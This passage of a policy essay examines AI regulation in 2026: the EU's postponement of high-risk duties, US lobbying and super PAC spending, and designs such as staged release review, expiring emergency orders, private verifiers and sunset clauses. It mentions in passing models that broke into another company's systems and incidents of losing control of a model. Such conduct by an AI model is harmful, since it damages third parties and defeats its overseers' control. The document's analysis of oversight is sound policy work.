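The clearest case of a legislature loosening an AI law at the industry's request is in Europe. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the model developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

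In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. They agreed to a one-year delay, to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The EU took 32 months to agree on the AI Act after the Commission first proposed it in April 2021, but less than six months to agree to postpone part of it. This comparison exaggerates the difference between adding rules and relaxing them, because changing dates is much simpler than writing a law. Still, correcting a decision that wrongly permitted something will often require a new duty, while a company that wants relief may need only a later date.

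Several governments also wanted a delay, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards setting out how companies could comply. The companies' requests for the delay are well documented, but their effect on the outcome has to be inferred.

They also did not get everything they wanted. In their letter, they had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties began on schedule in August 2025. The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026, and legislators agreed on the ban within about five months. The victims were identifiable, and the public could see what had gone wrong.

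### Lobbying in Washington

Spending on federal AI lobbying has risen quickly. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They received a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

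Most of the lobbying money comes from companies with many other interests in Washington. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*, from Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, puts eight large technology companies' 2025 lobbying spending at $71 million across all subjects. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million that year and Anthropic $3.1 million.

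Both developers then increased their spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report). Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter alone (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). It still led the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Companies will not report fourth-quarter spending until January 2027.

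These sums are small compared with what the companies could gain or lose. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A rule that lowered Anthropic's value by 0.1% would cost its owners about $1 billion, more than 300 times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. Olson's theory suggests the companies would spend even more than they do.

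The totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company can lobby on safety standards to strengthen them, weaken them or make them resemble its own.

### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

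Election spending indicates more clearly which side the money supported. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a tally showing that super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

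Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. WYSU (2026) reports that the nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state rules without adequate federal safeguards.

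Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator and was running for Congress. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed the weakened act.

| Race | Network and candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
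| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First for Bores | $13–15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
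| Florida 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's most prominent success, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First had outspent its rival and lost, so the race is poor evidence that the larger budget wins. The race could still frighten state politicians who are considering a safety bill, because they now know that it could bring $8 million of opposition in the next campaign.

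Leading the Future did badly in November, in large part for reasons unrelated to AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine defeats in the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Her count combines AI money with a larger amount from the cryptocurrency industry, so it is weak evidence about AI spending alone.

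The AI networks may not have been aiming mainly to win close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future put most of its later money into safe seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which these committees give modest sums to almost certain winners to buy or reward their loyalty. If it works, the results will appear in legislative committee votes in 2027.

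Cryptocurrency companies had tried the same approach two years earlier. They spent $130 million on the 2024 elections and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. In 2025 Congress passed a law that many of the companies wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. But in 2026 Brown ran again and won, despite more than $64 million of crypto spending against him. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the industry.

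Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, which it can spend when Congress takes up preemption again.

### Why some developers support regulation

Olson's and Stigler's theories are easiest to apply when an industry is united, and AI developers are not. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while trade groups opposed it. OpenAI has changed its position several times. It called for licensing powerful models in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2026 it supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, its first endorsement of a federal requirement to use outside assessors, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its president, meanwhile, was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted light regulation.

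Companies that disagree on some questions can still agree on those that matter most to the board. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that the two that industry did most to shape were the least demanding. One was Anthropic's proposal for legislation, which lacked the security requirements found in all the others. A developer may sincerely support a duty to publish its cutoff but oppose letting an official change it.

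Some support for regulation may be self-interested, as Stigler's railways illustrate. A $5 million audit costs 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.025 percent for one that earns $20 billion. A large developer could therefore welcome a rule that it can afford more easily than its smaller competitors can. This is one reason investors in small AI companies distrust safety laws that large companies endorse.

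This explanation does not fit the FRONTIER Act well, because OpenAI would have to hire a licensed verifier and most start-ups would not. The company may have expected other benefits, such as a federal standard replacing several state ones, or a requirement that large rivals accept the kind of outside scrutiny it was about to accept. Its executives may also have thought audits were a good idea, especially after their models had broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

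Whatever the motive, this kind of influence affects the content of laws more than how many are passed. A developer whose models comfortably meet a cutoff of 20 might support a statute that fixed that cutoff for everyone. Congress would then have regulated the industry but made the mistake harder to correct, because the largest companies would have a reason to oppose changing the cutoff to 10.

### Public opinion as a counterweight

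Voters are worried about AI and have begun to act on that worry. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Stan reports that on November 3, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The same night, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", won despite the industry's largest spending in any competitive general election.

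The ballot measures show that widespread public opposition can sometimes defeat a well-funded industry, but the circumstances unusually favoured the public. A data centre affects one district, and its neighbours worry about their own electricity bills, water and air. Each of them has a fairly large stake, they already know one another, and a local ballot lets them decide without persuading a legislature. The victims of a wrongly permitted AI model may have none of these advantages, and the United States has no national referendums.

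Public attention may explain why the industry lost some of these fights and won others. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, and that its advantage shrinks once the public pays attention. The ten-year moratorium was a simple proposal that governors and parents could understand, and it lost 99 to 1. The audit duty in SB 53 was added and then removed in a few lines of amendments that hardly any voter read. Europe's companies won a delay to rules that few people had heard of, but they could not have stopped the ban on fake sexual images.

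Voters would notice if the board blocked a popular chatbot, or if criminals shut down hospitals using a model it had approved. But few voters will follow a choice between a cutoff of 20 simulated networks and one of 10, while every developer affected will have a representative at the discussions.

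## How can a regulator keep its decisions open to correction?

A regulator that cannot count on the legislature to fix its mistakes can try to make decisions that are easier to correct without a new statute. Full deference doesn't help, because a wrongly permitted model stays in use until somebody outside the agency acts. A licensing system that requires approval for every frontier model makes the agency more likely to block models wrongly, and it keeps users waiting whenever the agency is short of staff. Legislators and researchers have proposed several designs between these two.

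### Stricter review for releases that nobody can undo

Suppose the developer in the example releases its model in stages, starting with its own staff and ending with published weights. The board could review each deployment lightly if the developer can withdraw it and thoroughly if the developer can't.

| Stage | Review | What the board checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Procedure check | Whether the developer followed its framework and can halt the model | Proceed |
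| Selected partners | Procedure check | Who the partners are and how fast the developer can cut one off | Proceed |
| Public access through servers | Reasonableness check | Whether a cutoff of 20 is defensible, and whether the developer would notice misuse | Proceed, with monthly reports |
| Open weights | Fresh decision | The board's own tests, with a full day on each network and the model's refusals removed | Refuse, because the model breaks into 23 networks |

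The board lets the public use the model through the developer's servers but refuses to let the developer publish the model's weights. The board can order the developer to withdraw the model from its servers, so it can tolerate a cutoff it would not have chosen. It could not withdraw published weights, so it applies its own cutoff of 10 before allowing publication.

Staged release also produces evidence about whether a model is safe. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and six months of public use would expose an unsafe model 80 percent of the time. If nothing goes wrong, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or 2.2 percent. With the figures used earlier for option value, waiting is better than publishing when that chance is above about 1.6 percent, so the board should still hold the weights back. If public use would expose an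 unsafe model 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 1.1 percent and publishing is better.

However, six months without incident on the servers may be weak evidence of what will happen after publication, because people using the model there have its safeguards on. This is why the board tests it with its refusals removed.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, already counts publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification", so the developer must publish a new risk report by then. The Under Secretary may also order a new assessment if the developer is in the largest tier. But no official has to approve the release. Congress could create a graded system by requiring an official decision only at that point.

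Companies that publish weights would object that this singles them out. Open models help smaller firms compete, and outside scientists can study them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) judged that these benefits probably outweighed the added risks at the frontier, but that this could change. The hacking ability of Zhipu's September model suggests that the balance may already have changed for some models.

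A fresh decision need not be a refusal, though. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little danger.

The lighter review of the earlier stages is justified only if the developer keeps its weights secure.

### Emergency orders that expire

Emergency orders under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be temporary. The Secretary of Commerce would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close and the Secretary gives reasons in writing.

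The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can cover internal use as well as release. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must comply |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send four congressional committees a copy |
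| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | A final order issued near day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own case. A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing early, because the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that comes before day 45.

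A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the danger passes. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

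Courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a judgment. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The court may overturn an arbitrary or unlawful order, but not merely because the judge would have decided differently.

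Under section 8, an 18-day order like the one against Anthropic's models could have started and ended without any court reviewing its factual basis. Anthropic would have received a statement of reasons and could have asked for a hearing, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. But the public might have learned less, because the Secretary has to publish final orders but doesn't have to publish provisional ones.

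Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds, so they could no longer use an export control letter to do it. They could apparently still use one under the bill's wording if they cited a smaller risk.

### Can officials show an imminent risk in time?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which could mean at least two things. On a narrow reading, the Secretary must show that a disaster is about to happen. Criminals rarely give warning before they attack a hospital, so the Secretary would often have to wait until an attack had begun. On a broad reading, a risk is present as soon as a sufficiently dangerous model is available to people who might misuse it. The Secretary could then act on a test showing that the model breaks into 23 networks, if experts thought this could lead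 to a disaster on the scale the bill requires. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide which reading is right.

Even on the broad reading, somebody has to produce the evidence. Verifiers must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, but only the largest developers have to hire verifiers. Other developers only have to report serious incidents, such as losing control of a model. Because these reports come after an incident, they would help officials prevent a second one more than the first.

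The high standard of proof is also poorly suited to such a short order. Suppose a mistaken block lasts 45 days, a mistaken permission lasts 24 months, and the monthly harm and benefit are the same as in the earlier inequality. Blocking then has the lower expected loss if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 percent and officials use the 45 days to find out whether it is safe. Congress could reasonably set a lower standard for a very short order, such as a 14-day hold while government testers finish a test, and require stronger evidence for anything longer.

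A lower standard would make the power easier to abuse. Glass (2025) warns in *Partisan Emergencies* that exceptional powers may become a normal way to govern, and that presidents may declare emergencies that many people don't believe exist. One example is President Trump's emergency declaration after Congress refused to fund a border wall.

An expiry date does not prevent this if the official who benefits from a power can easily renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. Presidents have continued the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, for more than four decades. Section 8 is stricter because each renewal requires a new finding that the developer can challenge in court.

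Putting an expiry date on an order that blocks a model protects developers from wrongful blocks much more than it protects the public from wrongful permissions. If officials are too busy to write a new finding, the model returns to the market even if it is unsafe. The order also does not bind other people who are using published weights.

### Rules that an agency can change

A legislature can also let an agency update the rules, so that correcting them doesn't require a new statute. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, shows why this might matter. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required another bill. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) points out that the figure would have been largely obsolete by January 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run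 of the model underlying R1, which was among the best systems in the world.

The Under Secretary would have to review the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. If developers' cutoffs proved too lax, the Under Secretary could tighten the requirements without asking Congress. Whether the Under Secretary could impose a cutoff of 10 is less clear. The rules must address how developers identify their risk thresholds, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer could challenge the cutoff in court on that ground.

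The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power through delegated acts, which are rules that amend or supplement specified parts of a law. The Commission can use them to change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it cannot change everything in the Act. Winter and Bullock quote a source that describes the Act's core definitions as "frozen". For example, the Act regulates models, not the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Ball also argues for regulating companies, because developers now update their models almost every week.

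Agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures, and Winter and Bullock accept that it is reasonable to worry about giving officials so much control over an important technology. They would limit the authority agencies receive and have elected politicians supervise its use. Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have let an agency update the definition of a covered model. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

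In the European Union, either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block one of the Commission's delegated acts by objecting within three months. Either can also extend that period by three months, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Congress cannot copy this directly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an agency without sending a measure to the president. The Congressional Review Act is the closest American equivalent.

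The FRONTIER Act limits the agency in a different way, by allowing it only to raise the computing threshold. This reassures small developers. Congress could let the agency move the threshold in either direction within a fixed range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, and still keep most of that reassurance, because small developers would know the lowest figure the agency could choose.

Updating rules this way still takes time, often a year or more, because an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its final choice. At the pace METR measured in November, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. An agency could save time by writing rules that adjust automatically, such as a requirement to repeat a test whenever a new technique noticeably improves the model's score.

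### Licensed private verifiers

Private verifiers could reopen a decision much faster than Congress or an agency writing rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would report on the largest developers at least every six months. They would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

Suppose a verifier approves the developer's safeguards in March because the model broke into only 14 networks. In May, researchers find a technique that raises the figure to 23, and the verifier concludes that the safeguards are inadequate. The verifier must report this within seven days, and the developer then has 21 days to tell the Under Secretary what it will do. An official could therefore have both the report and the response within four weeks, although the bill leaves open how far the developer must follow the verifier's advice.

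Ball proposes a more competitive system, in which government would license several private bodies and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing its models. The bodies could try different methods, so a mistaken standard at one would not bind the whole industry. California's SB 813, which stalled in committee in 2025, would have set up a similar scheme.

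The FRONTIER Act protects verifiers from most lawsuits but leaves developers liable, whereas Ball's design would protect developers. Protecting developers could weaken their incentive to prevent harm. In the earlier example, bearing a tenth of the harm from a cyber disaster was already too little to make the developer hold its model back. If criminals caused the disaster by misusing the model, Ball's protection could remove much of that tenth. The public would then depend heavily on the private body's standards.

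Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, bases one of his objections in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* on credit-rating agencies. These private companies gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis, and critics have long pointed out that they earned their fees from the companies whose products they rated. AI verifiers would have the same incentive to be lenient, and competition could strengthen it if developers switched to whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against this.

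The FRONTIER Act forbids auditors of large developers from having a financial interest in their clients, and developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result. It has no equivalent clause for verifiers, whose judgement matters more, and leaves the Under Secretary to set rules for their pay.

Evidence from India suggests that assessments become more reliable when the company being assessed doesn't choose or pay the assessor. In Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the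 factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The Under Secretary could try something similar by collecting fees from developers, assigning verifiers at random and repeating some of their tests. Random assignment would be less effective in an industry with only a few large developers, because a verifier that offended one of them could lose a large share of its future consulting work. Rules against such work would reduce the problem.

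Leicht also worries that private oversight would reduce governments' incentive to understand the technology, even though only governments can stop a dangerous release. He would therefore use private bodies only alongside serious investment in public expertise. The FRONTIER Act depends on such expertise because officials must revoke a verifier's licence when technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete.

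### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so inaction ends the law instead of preserving it. Suppose any disputed AI bill has a 20 percent chance of passing in a given Congress. A permanent rule that somebody wants to repeal then has an 80 percent chance of surviving that Congress, but a rule that expires during it has only a 20 percent chance. These chances don't depend on whether the rule is good.

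Expiry dates can help correct mistakes because a renewal vote gives legislators a reason to look for them, but legislators also need access to the evidence. The section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect phone records in bulk was due to expire on June 1, 2015. The Senate could not agree on an extension, the section lapsed, and Congress passed a law ending bulk collection the next day. Congress had already renewed the section several times while the programme was secret.

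Expiry can also remove protection that nearly everybody wants. For years, the Department of Homeland Security inspected about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to check that terrorists could not easily attack or steal from them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme. Senator Rand Paul then objected to a request for unanimous consent in the Senate, and the department's authority expired on July 28.

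An AI safety law with a sunset clause could end the same way. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Developers who disliked an expiring safety rule would only need to delay its renewal, which is usually easier than getting a law repealed.

Congress could instead attach expiry dates to provisions that benefit well-organised companies. Roll Call reported that the June draft limited preemption to three years, so companies would have had to persuade Congress to extend it. The July text has no end date, so anyone who wanted to restore the states' powers would have to get a new law through Congress.

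Legislators can also choose what happens when a rule expires. Suppose a statute sets the cutoff at 20 for two years, then lowers it to 10 unless Congress votes to keep it at 20. Developers would have a reason to ask for a vote and to explain why 20 is safe. If Congress did nothing, the public would have a stricter rule instead of no rule. But inaction could then cause wrongful blocks, especially if ordinary models had passed the lower cutoff by then.

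A scheduled review is milder. The Commission's power to issue delegated acts lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or Council objects. The FRONTIER Act's annual review would also leave the rules in force. But an agency can complete a review and change nothing. Requiring it to publish evidence on how the rules had worked would at least give critics something to challenge.

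### Building capacity before it is needed

Most of these designs depend on officials who understand the technology. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose building that expertise now while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. They call this "radical optionality" because it aims to give governments as many workable options as possible if advanced AI turns out to need stricter control. They argue that building the necessary institutions would take years, so governments that waited for clear evidence of danger would start too late.

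The proposed measures include confidential reports to government, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and better security for model weights. Governments would hire more technical staff than they currently need and could keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. Congress would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a permanent basis in law, more money and a wider role. It would override state laws only after deciding what federal law should replace them.

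Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money on this. They argue that so much is at stake that even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. That argument doesn't help a government choose between projects, because supporters of almost any project could claim it has a small chance of an enormous benefit. A government with a limited number of qualified engineers still has to decide whether they should test models, supervise verifiers or improve security.

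Winter and Bullock also accept that a stronger agency could look for reasons to use its strength. But they think that elected politicians can supervise the agency, and that most of their measures give officials information rather than the power to punish. They leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could use such powers against its opponents. Their example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the government appeared to punish the company for its position in contract negotiations.

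This caution leaves a gap if a danger arises suddenly. A week before a developer planned to publish a model's weights, CAISI might discover that the model could break into most hospital networks. Better staff and reports would have helped CAISI find the problem, but it would still have no power to stop the release, and Congress could hardly pass a law in a week. To make it possible to stop such a release, Congress would have to create a limited power in advance, with checks such as those in section 8.

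The institute's response to the summer's security incidents goes further. At an August event, its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and "well-defined government response capabilities", according to LawAI (2026).

The institute also proposes that Congress pass a rule now but delay its effect until AI can make compliance cheap. In one example, a ban on exporting models with certain dangerous abilities would start only when the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models. The system's false positive and false negative rates could each be no higher than 1 percent, and it could cost no more than $10,000 per model.

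This would give people who fear early regulation a delay, while securing the law that people who fear late regulation want. But as the proposal notes, an administration opposed to the rule could delay it by never making the finding. Congress could prevent this by also setting a date when the rule would take effect even without the finding.
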